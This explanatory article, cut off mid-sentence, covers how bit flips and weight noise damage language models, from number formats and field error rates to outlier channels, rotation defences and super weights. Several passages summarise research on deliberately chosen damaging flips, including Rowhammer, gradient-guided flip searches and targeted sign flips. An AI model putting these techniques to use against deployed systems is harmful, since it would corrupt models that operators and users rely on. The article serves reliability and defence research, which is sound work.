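# Sensitivity of neural network weights to bit flips and parameter noise

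## How weights are stored and what a flipped bit does to one

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of learned numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using large amounts of example data, until the network's outputs are close to what its developers want. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has billions of weights. They store its knowledge of grammar and facts, as well as any values its developers have trained into it, such as a tendency to decline harmful requests. The model has no separate list of rules that would stay the same if the weights changed.

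Stored weights can change after training. A particle from space can strike a memory chip and turn a 0 into a 1. A worn or badly made chip can return the wrong number. Engineers also round weights on purpose so that a model fits into less memory. The effect of a change depends first on how the computer stores the weight, because some bits affect the weight's value far more than others.

### Weights, activations and scores

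A network arranges its weights in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and hands a new list to the next layer. One number in that new list comes from a sum of the form

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the w's are weights and the x's are the incoming numbers. Most layers then apply some simple further function to y. The x's and y's are activations, meaning numbers that the network computes while it processes an input. Activations last for a moment and differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay put. A wrong activation therefore spoils one calculation. A wrong weight takes part in every calculation that uses it until someone reloads the right value.

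Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. In the simplest way of running a model, it picks the token with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the two highest scores are 9.1 for "Paris" and 6.0 for "Lyon". The margin is 3.1, which makes "Paris" about 22 times as probable as "Lyon". A disturbance that moves every score by less than half the margin cannot change the choice, but when the margin is only 0.02, almost any disturbance might.

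Researchers often sum up the quality of a language model in one figure, its perplexity. They run the model over a text and note, at each step, the probability p that it gave to the token that really came next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all tokens)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have one of 1, so lower is better. Because perplexity is an average over a whole text, behaviour that shows up only in rare situations barely changes it.

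### The BF16 format, bit by bit

Many large models keep their weights in a format called BF16, short for "brain floating point", which uses 16 bits per weight. At that size a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes, or about 1.1 trillion bits. The format works like scientific notation, with powers of two in place of powers of ten. One bit gives the sign. Eight bits, the exponent field, set the power of two that scales the number. The last seven bits, the mantissa, fill in the detail between one power of two and the next. If s is the sign bit, E the exponent field read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and M the mantissa read as a whole number from 0 to 127, then

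weight = (−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + M/128)

Subtracting 127 allows negative exponents, so the format can represent small numbers as well as large ones. An E of 0 is reserved for zero and some extremely small numbers, and an E of 255 is reserved for infinity and an error value called NaN ("not a number").

The weight 0.015625, an ordinary size for a weight in a language model, equals 1/64, or 2^-6. Its exponent field holds 121, since 121 − 127 = −6, and its mantissa is zero because the number is an exact power of two. In binary, 121 is 01111001, so the weight is stored as 0 01111001 0000000. A bit flip changes one of these digits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The table shows the result of flipping the sign bit, each of the eight exponent bits, and the highest and lowest mantissa bits.

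| Bit that flips | Change | New exponent field | New weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 → 1 | 121 | −0.015625 | same size, opposite sign |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 0 → 1 | 249 | 2^122, about 5 × 10^36 | enormous |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 1 → 0 | 57 | 2^-70, about 8 × 10^-22 | in effect zero |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | 1 → 0 | 89 | 2^-38, about 4 × 10^-12 | in effect zero |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 1 → 0 | 105 | 2^-22, about 0.0000002 | in effect zero |
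| Exponent bit worth 8 | 1 → 0 | 113 | 2^-14, about 0.00006 | 256 times smaller |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0 → 1 | 125 | 0.25 | 16 times larger |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 0 → 1 | 123 | 0.0625 | 4 times larger |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 1 → 0 | 120 | 0.0078125 | halved |
| Top mantissa bit | 0 → 1 | 121 | 0.0234375 | half as large again |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0 → 1 | 121 | about 0.015747 | 0.8% larger |

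Most of these changes are mild. Flipping any one of the seven mantissa bits increases this weight by at most half. Five of the exponent flips shrink it, and a network with billions of weights can usually tolerate losing one. Flipping the sign causes twice the error of deleting the weight, because the layer's sum then subtracts the weight's contribution instead of omitting it, but the error is still only about 0.03. The flip to 0.25 is more of a problem, because the new value looks plausible but is sixteen times too large.

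Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 changes a weight far more than flipping any other bit. It adds 128 to the exponent field, which multiplies the weight by 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38.

This outcome is the normal one because of the offset of 127. A weight is smaller than 2 in magnitude exactly when its exponent field is 127 or less, which means the top exponent bit, worth 128, is 0. Nearly all the weights of a trained language model are smaller than 2, most of them far smaller, so flipping the top exponent bit almost always changes it from 0 to 1. If a stray particle is equally likely to hit any of the sixteen bits, about one random flip in sixteen makes the weight enormous.

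Flipping the top exponent bit affects a few weights differently. A weight of exactly zero becomes 2, which is large for a weight but not astronomical. A weight between 1 and 2 in size gets the special exponent value 255, which makes it infinity or NaN. In a weight of 2 or more, the top exponent bit is already 1, so the flip shrinks the weight to almost zero. So few weights fall into these groups that the one-in-sixteen figure barely changes.

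A random flip in a BF16 weight has a one in sixteen chance of hitting the top exponent bit, so the probability that k independent flips all miss it is (15/16)^k. That probability falls below one half at eleven flips and is about 4% at fifty. An experiment that flips random bits in a BF16 model therefore measures the combined effect of small changes to many weights and a huge change to any weight whose top exponent bit flips.

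### Eight-bit integers

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a small set of values. A common format, INT8, stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127. A group of weights shares a scale, and each weight's value is its stored integer multiplied by that scale.

INT8 has no exponent bits. Its eight places are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the stored number is the sum of the places that hold a 1. The number 3 is 00000011. Flipping its top bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3, or −125. If the scale is 0.001 and the largest weight in the group is 0.127, the flip turns 0.003 into −0.125. The new weight has the wrong sign and is about forty times too large in magnitude, but it is still smaller in magnitude than the group's largest weight. In BF16, a damaged weight can exceed its neighbours by a factor of 10^38. Flipping the top bit in INT8 always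 changes the stored integer by 128, so the error is 128 times the scale, and flipping any other bit causes a smaller error.

This protection is incomplete because the scale is also stored in memory, often as a floating-point number. If its top exponent bit flips, every nonzero weight in the group becomes huge at once. A flip is unlikely to hit that bit, however. A group of 128 INT8 weights with one BF16 scale takes up 1,040 bits, only one of which is the scale's top exponent bit, whereas one in every sixteen bits is a top exponent bit when the weights themselves are stored in BF16.

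### What disturbs a weight

Radiation is the best-known cause of bit flips. Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere and set off showers of secondary particles, and the ones that cause flips at ground level are mostly fast neutrons. *Cosmic challenge* (Brazil, 2021) explains that a neutron that interacts with the semiconductor deposits charge, which can change the state of a bit without damaging the chip. Rewriting the correct value fixes the error. The neutron rate roughly doubles with each kilometre of altitude in the lower atmosphere, so a data centre on a mountain has more flips than one at sea level.

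Unlike a particle strike, a defect from manufacturing or aging stays in the chip and can corrupt the same place repeatedly. Defects also occur in the circuits that do arithmetic, where they can produce wrong results even if the memory is sound. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) used over three million simulator hours to inject faults into individual logic gates of a production-class GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI models) and record the results. Some results turned into zero, infinity or NaN. Among those with flipped bits, single-bit flips were a minority. A single-bit flip is therefore a better model of a particle strike on memory than of a defect in an arithmetic unit. Arithmetic faults also corrupt activations first, and reach the stored weights only if the chip writes its results back, as it does during training.

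People can also cause bit flips deliberately. Security researchers have shown that software can flip bits in memory it has no permission to change, most famously with Rowhammer. An attacker can look for the most damaging bits, whereas neutrons flip bits at random. Attack experiments therefore show how much damage a given number of flips can do, rather than the usual damage measured by random-flip experiments.

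Analog hardware and rounding usually make small changes to many weights, whereas a bit flip changes one weight out of billions, sometimes drastically. Some experimental chips represent each weight as a physical quantity, such as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, which is never exactly right. The result is weight noise, meaning small random changes to many or all weights at once. Rounding also changes nearly every weight slightly, but its errors are fixed once the rounding is done. Each error is at most half the gap between neighbouring allowed values, except where engineers clip the largest weights.

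### Measured error rates on the ground

Memory error rates are hard to measure because many systems do not log the errors they repair. Servers and data-centre GPUs use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. Published field figures tend to count only the errors that the hardware could not correct.

Older measurements without that protection give some idea of the raw error rate. Brazil described a 2016 study in which Leonardo Bautista-Gomez and Simon McIntosh-Smith scanned a cluster of 1,000 computer nodes that had no error correction and found 55,000 memory errors in a year. That averages 55 per node, but memory errors tend to cluster on a few bad machines, so the average may not be typical of any node. Some errors involved several bits at once, and Bautista-Gomez said standard correction would have missed some of those. Brazil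 also reported that Paolo Rech and Christopher Frost exposed GPUs to neutrons at about 1.5 billion times the natural rate and estimated from the result that a GPU would normally have one error every 3.2 years, which is tolerable for a single machine. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an error about every 17 minutes, though the estimate comes from chips several generations old.

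*Corrigendum to: A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (2024) reports how often ordinary server memory from two vendors, using the usual kind of error correction, had faults bad enough to cause an uncorrectable error. The rates were 17.16 and 22.94 faults per billion hours of a single memory chip's operation. At those rates, a server with sixteen memory modules of eighteen chips each would have such a fault roughly once every 17 to 23 years, and an operator with 10,000 of these servers would see one or two a day. About 23% of all faults in the data affected more than one bit.

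GPU memory at first appears even more reliable in a recent field study. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) analyzed 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 Nvidia A40 and A100 GPUs recorded only 32 double-bit errors, which the hardware can detect but not correct. That is one error per 62 years of GPU operation. Most occurred during the machine's testing phase, in a few GPUs that the operators probably replaced afterwards.

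This is not a rate of bit flips, for two reasons. Delta did not log single-bit errors, because the hardware corrected them automatically. The logs also hold 38,905 "uncontained" memory errors, which the GPU failed to confine to the program that ran into them. One GPU produced 99% of these, and in one case the errors went on for 17 days before anyone resolved them. Cui and colleagues left them out when they concluded that GPU memory is over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU hardware. That exclusion is defensible for measuring how a healthy GPU performs. But the faulty GPU matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model's weights are intact, because a model running on it would have faced a stream of errors while models on neighbouring GPUs had none.

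### AI chips in orbit

Companies have begun to put AI chips in space, where there is far more radiation than on the ground. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) distinguishes temporary errors, such as flipped bits, from the slow degradation that radiation causes over a mission. It lists corrupted weights among the problems that designers must keep from affecting a mission's outputs.

Google has published the most detailed figures, in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers put the company's Trillium TPU, a data-centre chip for machine learning, in a proton beam while it ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. They estimated that a well-shielded chip in the intended low orbit would absorb about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation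 dose) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. The chip's main memory began to show irregularities only at 2,000 rad, and nothing failed permanently because of accumulated dose up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested.

Among transient errors, silent data corruption (wrong data that triggers no error signal) occurred about once per 14 to 20 rad, depending on the program, or roughly 8 to 10 times a year per chip at the expected dose. Uncorrectable errors in main memory occurred once per 44 rad, or three to four times a year. This memory error rate in orbit is about 200 times the rate on Delta, which had one double-bit error per 62 GPU-years, although the two figures come from different chips with different memory. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues judged the rate of silent corruption probably acceptable for running models, since at one query a second, about one in three million would go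 wrong. They left open how it would affect training, where an error can end up in the weights.

Even this test could not measure the raw rate of flips in stored weights, because the memory's software reports corrected single-bit errors only above a threshold that the vendor sets. The researchers traced the silent corruptions mainly to the chip's logic and its small on-chip memory. A weight corrupted there on its way to the arithmetic units is normally correct again the next time the chip fetches it from main memory.

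Tests in space have only just started. Google launched a prototype satellite with four TPUs on October 1, 2026, and Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, reported that the mission will examine how the chips cope with radiation and extreme temperatures over about a year. The chips run a version of Gemma, one of Google's open-weight language models, in 15-minute bursts because shedding heat is difficult. By the end of the month the satellite had returned its first AI response, which Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, described as the first from a data-centre-class TPU in orbit. Until the satellite's year is up, proton beam tests remain the better guide to error rates. On December 1, Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reported that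 Nvidia had also redesigned its Vera Rubin computing platform for space.

### Gradual, visible or silent

A model stored in BF16 may fail abruptly when bits flip, since a single weight of 5 × 10^36 could reduce its output to gibberish. Operators are unlikely to miss such a failure, but engineers hope for graceful degradation, in which performance falls gradually as damage grows. A network that loses one point of accuracy for every thousand flipped bits, for example, gives its operators time to notice and repair it.

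Silent failures are harder to deal with. These are changes in behaviour that cause no crash, error message or obvious loss of quality. The term is narrower than silent data corruption, which also includes flips that most likely change no behaviour, such as a flip in the lowest mantissa bit.

*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a proton-beam test of a chip running an image classifier, with no added protection against radiation, on a repeating set of ten images. During one disturbance, the classifier wrongly answered 39 inputs in a row with a category that none of the ten images belonged to. The program kept running at its normal pace, and the system log, a limited memory test and samples of the power draw showed nothing unusual. Memon and colleagues caught the errors because they knew the right answers in advance.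 They could not establish which component was responsible, so the episode does not prove that a stored weight had changed.

Language models often can't be checked against a list of right answers, especially on values. As a stand-in, researchers most often measure refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests. A damaged model might lose this tendency at the same pace as its grammar and factual knowledge, in which case an ordinary quality check such as perplexity would reveal the damage. It might also keep writing fluent, accurate text while refusing less or refusing the wrong things, which perplexity would do little to detect. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens, and after how much damage. The answer matters for everyday operation and for the much bolder claim that digitally stored values could last for billions of years.

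## How one wrong weight spreads through a network

A wrong weight first alters a single activation. The error then passes through the later layers, and whatever remains at the end shifts the scores of the possible next tokens. Most errors fade on the way. Whether an error fades depends on its size and on which activation the wrong weight multiplies.

### From the weight to the next token

If a weight changes by Δw while everything else stays the same, its layer's sum changes by

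Δy = x × Δw

where x is the activation that the weight multiplies. The INT8 flip described earlier, which turned 0.003 into −0.125, has a Δw of −0.128. If x is 0.2, the output falls by about 0.026. If x is 6, it falls by 0.77, thirty times as much.

At this point only one number in the layer's output is wrong. Many networks then replace negative numbers with zero, which removes an error that only made a negative number more negative. Otherwise the next layer uses the wrong number in every sum, so all of its outputs are slightly off.

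A language model is a stack of blocks, about thirty of them in many models with a few billion weights. Each block is a group of layers that computes an adjustment to a running list of numbers and adds it:

new list = old list + adjustment

Engineers call this addition a residual connection. It limits the harm from a damaged block, because the old list bypasses the block unchanged. But once a block adds a wrong number to the running list, the error stays there unless a later block cancels it.

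Before a block's layers use the running list, the model normalizes it. The most common method divides every number by the list's root mean square (the square root of the average squared value), so that the typical size is always about 1. In a list of 4,096 numbers, all about 1 in size, adding 0.5 to one number changes the root mean square by less than 0.02%, and the other numbers hardly move. Adding a million to one number raises the root mean square to about 15,600. After the division, the wrong number is 64 and the others are about 0.00006, so the next layers receive almost nothing but the error. An error of a billion has nearly the same result, because normalization keeps the wrong number from exceeding 64. Still larger values can exceed the range of the number format, and then the calculation may produce infinity or NaN.

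Errors also spread from one token to another. Each block includes attention, a step that uses numbers the model saved for earlier tokens in the calculation for the current one. If those numbers are wrong, the error can affect every later token.

After the last block, the model turns the running list into a score for each possible token, and the chosen token changes only if the remaining error is large enough to give another token the highest score. If the choice changes, the model continues its answer from the wrong token.

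Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured how much a single flipped bit hurts a model's performance. They flipped one bit at a time in three open models of 4 to 9 billion weights, running in the 16-bit format float16, and scored them on 13 tasks. The average losses were small. Flipping a bit in a weight while the model was reading the prompt lowered accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 76.3% to 74.9%, averaged over the three models. Accuracy on programming problems fell further, from 42.4% to 38.2%. A program can run to hundreds of tokens, and a wrong weight is used in computing all of them. When Huang and colleagues instead flipped a bit in an activation, which corrupts only one pass through the network, programming accuracy fell to 40.2%.

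These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very damaging ones. In a test of errors in activations, flipping the top exponent bit cut one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 62.8%, while flips in every other position left it above 80%. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so this flip multiplies a number by 65,536, compared with 3 × 10^38 in BF16. Accordingly, Huang and colleagues rank BF16 as the format least resilient to flips and quantized integers as the most resilient.

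The effect of an error also depends on its position in the text. In one worked maths answer, Huang and colleagues injected 100 errors at every fourth token. At most positions the errors had almost no effect, but at two of them up to 10% of the errors made the final answer wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that these tokens carried numbers or turning points in the reasoning. A small margin at those two positions would also produce this pattern.

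The most sensitive part of a block was the down-projection, which compresses a wide internal list back to the width of the running list. Errors in the last block's down-projection reduced one model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. The layer that widens the list was the most resilient. Huang and colleagues explain that widening dilutes an error over many numbers, while narrowing concentrates it. The down-projection may also be more sensitive because its output goes straight into the running list, with no function in between that could zero out an error.

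### Estimating the damage from the gradient

Testing every weight of a large model one by one would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect from the gradient. The gradient g of a weight is the slope of the model's loss as that weight changes, and for a language model the loss is usually the natural logarithm of the perplexity. For a small change,

ΔL ≈ g × Δw

If the gradient g of the loss with respect to a weight is 0.5, increasing the weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005 and the perplexity by about 0.5%. The gradient includes the effect of all the later layers, and one backward pass computes it for every weight.

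The estimate fails for huge changes because a slope describes the curve only near the starting point. If the top exponent bit of that weight flips and the weight becomes 5 × 10^36, the formula predicts a loss of more than 10^36, whereas guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of only 11.5. If the gradient were negative, the formula would predict an enormous improvement. The real curve flattens, partly because normalization makes a value of a billion do the same damage as a value of a million.

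The formula can also underestimate damage. Training stops near a point where the average slope is close to zero, so the first-order estimate suggests that hardly any weight matters. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, therefore add the next term of the expansion:

ΔL ≈ g × Δw + ½ × h × (Δw)²

where h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. When g is near zero, doubling the change quadruples the damage. This version works further out than the first, but it too is a local approximation and is useless for a weight of 10^36.

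In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) used a standard gradient-based method to look for damaging bit flips in a model with 1.8 billion weights. With no limit on the size of the change, the run ended in a numerical error after four flips, with accuracy still at 73%. When they allowed only changes that kept each weight within its layer's normal range, accuracy fell to 1% after 13 flips.

### Very large errors

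If a weight becomes enormous, its place in the network hardly matters. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) showed this for image classifiers in *Terminal Brain Damage*, when many researchers expected networks to degrade gracefully. They studied 19 classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. In the eight smallest, they flipped every bit of every weight in turn and measured the accuracy each time. In the larger ones, they tested a sample. They estimated that 40 to 50% of the weights in a typical classifier had at least one bit that, flipped alone, cut accuracy by more than 10%. In most of the classifiers, the worst single flip cut it by over 90%.

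The share is close to half because most of these networks replace negative activations with zero. A positive weight that becomes huge usually produces a huge positive activation, which passes through, while a negative weight that becomes huge produces a negative activation, which becomes zero. When Hong and colleagues tested a small classifier that let negative activations through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%.

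A weight can be vulnerable even if flipping most of its bits does no serious damage. If half the weights in a 32-bit network are vulnerable, but only through their top exponent bit, about one random flip in 64 does serious damage, which is still a high rate for a system that has to run for years.

Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, did not prevent the damage. After training, it rescales activations by fixed averages, so it does not shrink a spike as dividing by the current root mean square does. Capping every activation at 6 in the classifier AlexNet worked much better, reducing the vulnerable share from 47% to 3%. Low-precision weights, which cannot become huge, reduced the share from 50% to 1 or 2% in a small classifier.

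In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in transformers. They found that weights, activations and gradients each had their own pattern of sensitivity, both when a model runs and when developers fine-tune it (train it further). Their remedy protects the exponent bits and fine-tunes the model to correct for errors. With bit flips present, it improved the perplexity of the language model GPT-2 by 36.35 points compared with an unprotected copy.

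### Outlier channels

Quantized weights cannot become extremely large, so if a quantized model collapses after a single flip, something else must be the cause. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found one such cause in the activations. They stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, as 8-bit integers and flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000, leaving the quantization scales unchanged. The layers they targeted have about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits.

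Most of the 500 trials left the perplexity near its normal value of about 25. It rose above 100, which Liu and Chen counted as a collapse, in 26 trials (5.2%), and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

Liu and Chen then took representative collapsed trials and narrowed down the set of flipped bits until they found single flips that could cause a collapse. One such flip alone raised the perplexity from 25 to about 2,480. All the failures they traced involved weights that multiply the same incoming activation. That activation reached about 6, while those around it stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

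Such a position is an outlier channel. Because Δy = x × Δw, a given weight error changes the output thirty times as much there as at the edge of the normal activation range. Liu and Chen also found a link between large activations and severe damage in two larger models. A single bit flip raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5 to about 22,000, and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 6 to about 428,000. In both cases, the damaged weight multiplied the channel with the largest activations in its layer.

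The collapse rate gives a rough idea of how rare these bits are. If a model has K dangerous bits, each of which causes a collapse when flipped, the chance that none of them flips in a trial is (1 − 0.0003)^K. Setting this equal to 94.8%, the share of trials that survived, gives a K of about 180 among some 680 million bits, or one in 4 million. In a separate test of Qwen2.5-7B at the same flip rate, 34 of 1,000 trials collapsed, which implies about 115 dangerous bits among 52 billion. Both estimates assume that every collapse came from one such bit, but Liu and Chen traced only some of the collapses.

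### Rotation as a remedy

Liu and Chen's remedy is to spread the outlier over many channels. A rotation of a list of numbers mixes them without changing the sum of their squares. The simplest case takes two numbers, a and b, and replaces them with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

The pair (6, 0) becomes (4.24, 4.24). The squares still add up to 36, but the largest number has shrunk by a factor of √2. Applying the same step to pairs of these results spreads the 6 over four channels, with 3 in each. Spreading it evenly over d channels leaves 6/√d in each.

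OPT-125M's running list has 768 channels. Spreading the traced outlier over all of them would make its share 6/√768, or about 0.22, which is close to the edge of the normal range. Liu and Chen's method mixes channels in blocks whose sizes are powers of two, so the outlier spreads over only 512 channels and its share is about 0.27.

To keep the layer's output the same, the engineer applies the opposite rotation to the weights. If X is the list of activations, W the table of weights and Q the rotation, then

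XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

because Q times its transpose Qᵀ leaves everything unchanged. The engineer computes QᵀW once, in advance, and stores the result as 8-bit integers. Only XQ remains to be computed while the model runs. Apart from rounding, the layer gives the same answers as before.

Before the rotation, a weight error of 0.128 in the outlier channel shifted the output by 0.77. When the rotation spreads the outlier evenly over all 768 channels, its contribution to the shift falls to about 0.028. The total shift can be larger because each new channel also mixes in the other old channels. The rotation removes the rare position where the error is thirty times larger, but it makes some previously harmless flips a little worse. It preserves the sum of squares, so the average squared output error from a weight error of a given size at a random position stays the same.

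Liu and Chen tested this on four models with 1,000 random-flip trials each. They also tested a plain Hadamard rotation, which treats all channels alike and which engineers already use to make rounding less harmful.

| Model | Collapses without rotation | Worst perplexity without rotation | Worst with Liu and Chen's rotation | Worst with plain Hadamard rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 of 1,000 | 226 | 15.52 | 15.49 |
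| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 of 1,000 | 153 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 of 1,000 | 934 | 6.36 | 6.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 of 1,000 | about 32,500 | 8.43 | 8.39 |

No model collapsed with either rotation. For three of the four models, this is weak evidence that rotation helps, because they collapsed only once or twice without protection, and zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B and the sharp drop in worst-case perplexity in all four models are stronger evidence. The plain rotation protected against random flips as well as the new one did.

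Liu and Chen's rotation protects better than the plain rotation against flips that an attacker picks for maximum damage, at least in small models. Without protection, all eight models in this test exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With Liu and Chen's rotation, six of the eight stayed below 100 for all 100 flips, and OPT-125M stayed below it until the 79th flip, compared with the 40th under the plain rotation. The protection depended on which channels were mixed most thoroughly. When Liu and Chen kept the same amount of mixing in Llama-2-7B but assigned it to channels at random, the perplexity after 100 flips was about 181,000 instead of 5.31.

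On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the method added 0.1 to 0.6% to the storage for the weights. Models took 5 to 14% longer to process a prompt and 0.5 to 10% longer to generate each token. These increases are modest, but the method protects only the large tables of weights. It leaves out the scales, the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the learned weights in the normalization steps, which a rotation would change in a way that the opposite rotation cannot undo.

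### Single flips that look normal

A flipped weight can also do severe damage in BF16 without becoming huge. Guo and colleagues considered only flips that kept the weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In BF16, one such flip was enough to reduce each model's score to 0% on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and a test of recognizing positive and negative film reviews. Before the flip, the models had scored 53 to 77% on MMLU and 83 to 96% on the film reviews.

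Quantization helped somewhat. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights, one flip pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases. A single flip did not do this to Gemma3-12B on either test.

These results are worst cases, because Guo and colleagues searched for the most damaging flips, scored each on only 100 questions and reported the best of three runs. For a given BF16 model and test, they found between 7 and 62 flips that each pushed accuracy below chance. The true numbers may be higher, since they tried only 100 candidates per run, but even several thousand would be a tiny fraction of the more than 100 billion bits in a typical model of this size. Flips found with one test also caused damage on others. In Llama-3.1-8B, flips found with MMLU reduced the film-review score from 89% to 0% and the score on a science test from 79% to 32%.

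Sign flips show this even more clearly, because they leave the size of the weight unchanged. Galil and colleagues flipped signs in three language models and tested the models on 50 maths questions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Targeted sign flips needed to reach 0% | Accuracy after random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 | 70% after 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 14 | 80% after 100 |
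| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 17 | 92% after 100 |

With 50 questions, each one counts for two percentage points, so the random flips reduced the number of correct answers by between one and four. In 48 image classifiers, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. But in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a single random flip of the top exponent bit reduced accuracy to 6%.

Qwen3-30B-A3B failed after only two sign flips, which is surprising for a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small subnetworks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them, so most tokens should avoid a damaged expert. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a mixture-of-experts model did withstand random weight errors better than a related model without experts. Galil and colleagues attribute the collapse to attention. In one of their runs with a flipped exponent bit, the damaged expert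 helped process the prompt but not generate the first several tokens of the answer. Those tokens were still gibberish, presumably because attention used wrong numbers saved from the prompt. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* also reports that a very small number of experts are crucial in open models of this type.

The studies disagree about which part of a network is most fragile. Galil and colleagues did the most damage in the early blocks of two of their three language models. Guo and colleagues found that the dangerous bits clustered near the start of a Llama model and in layers 11 to 17 of the 48-layer Gemma3-12B. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when the error occurred in the last three or four blocks, though in one typical test the difference was only one or two percentage points.

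The results probably disagree because the studies tested different kinds of error. Huang and colleagues measured the average effect of a brief error in an activation, which has more chances to fade if it starts early. The other two groups looked for the worst possible change to a weight, which affects every token. An error large enough to persist does more harm if it starts early, because more blocks then receive wrong inputs.

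### Super weights

In all these experiments a weight took on a wrong value, but a few weights seem to be so important that a model fails if they are missing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single weight to zero could raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Llama-7B has one of these weights, which they call super weights, and other models they examined have up to six.

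According to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of its own research, a super weight usually sits in the down-projection of an early block, where it produces one extremely large activation. Residual connections carry that activation through the rest of the network, in the same position and at the same size whatever the prompt. The activation lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Removing the super weight removes this activation, so those words become far more likely and the text stops making sense.

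Apple reports that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than the super weight, made the model only slightly worse, so size alone does not identify a super weight.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the test on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026). In five, they zeroed the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five models collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to about 48,000, and the perplexity of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B became infinite. The other five models, which included newer Llama models, a Qwen and a Gemma, showed no measurable change.

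The replication by Subramanian and colleagues confirms super weights in the OLMo, Phi, Mistral and Llama families but leaves the question open for the second five models. They had no list of super weights for those five, so they removed the two largest weights from the down-projections instead. This had no effect, but given Apple's finding about large weights, that result would be expected whether or not the models have super weights. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the effect does not apply to all language models.

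Their training experiments suggest that the model is also sensitive to changes in weights beyond the one or two whose removal breaks it. When they trained only 4,096 weights they had ranked as super weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

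Super weights are an exception to the rule that a network can tolerate losing one weight. An exponent flip that shrinks a BF16 weight almost to zero has nearly the same effect as removing it, which is harmless for an ordinary weight but not for a super weight. A random flip is very unlikely to hit a super weight. Llama-3-8B has three known super weights among its 8 billion weights, so the chance is about one in 2.7 billion per flip.

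## Random noise on all the weights at once

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists argued that neural networks should survive damage better than ordinary computer programs. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues made the case in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a work on neural networks as models of the mind. An ordinary computer stores each fact at a particular address and loses the fact if that address fails. In a distributed representation, each fact is a pattern across many units, and each connection between units helps to store many facts. Losing one connection therefore makes the network slightly worse at recalling many facts but erases none of them. The idea appealed to psychologists because brain injuries, too, often weaken an ability without removing it.

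This reasoning is the basis for expecting graceful degradation. It assumes that the connections contribute fairly equally to the output and that errors in different connections are unrelated. Super weights and outlier channels are exceptions to the first assumption. The second assumption holds for weight noise but not for changes that follow a pattern.

### Why random errors cancel

Take one output of a layer, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and add a random error ε to each weight. The output is then wrong by

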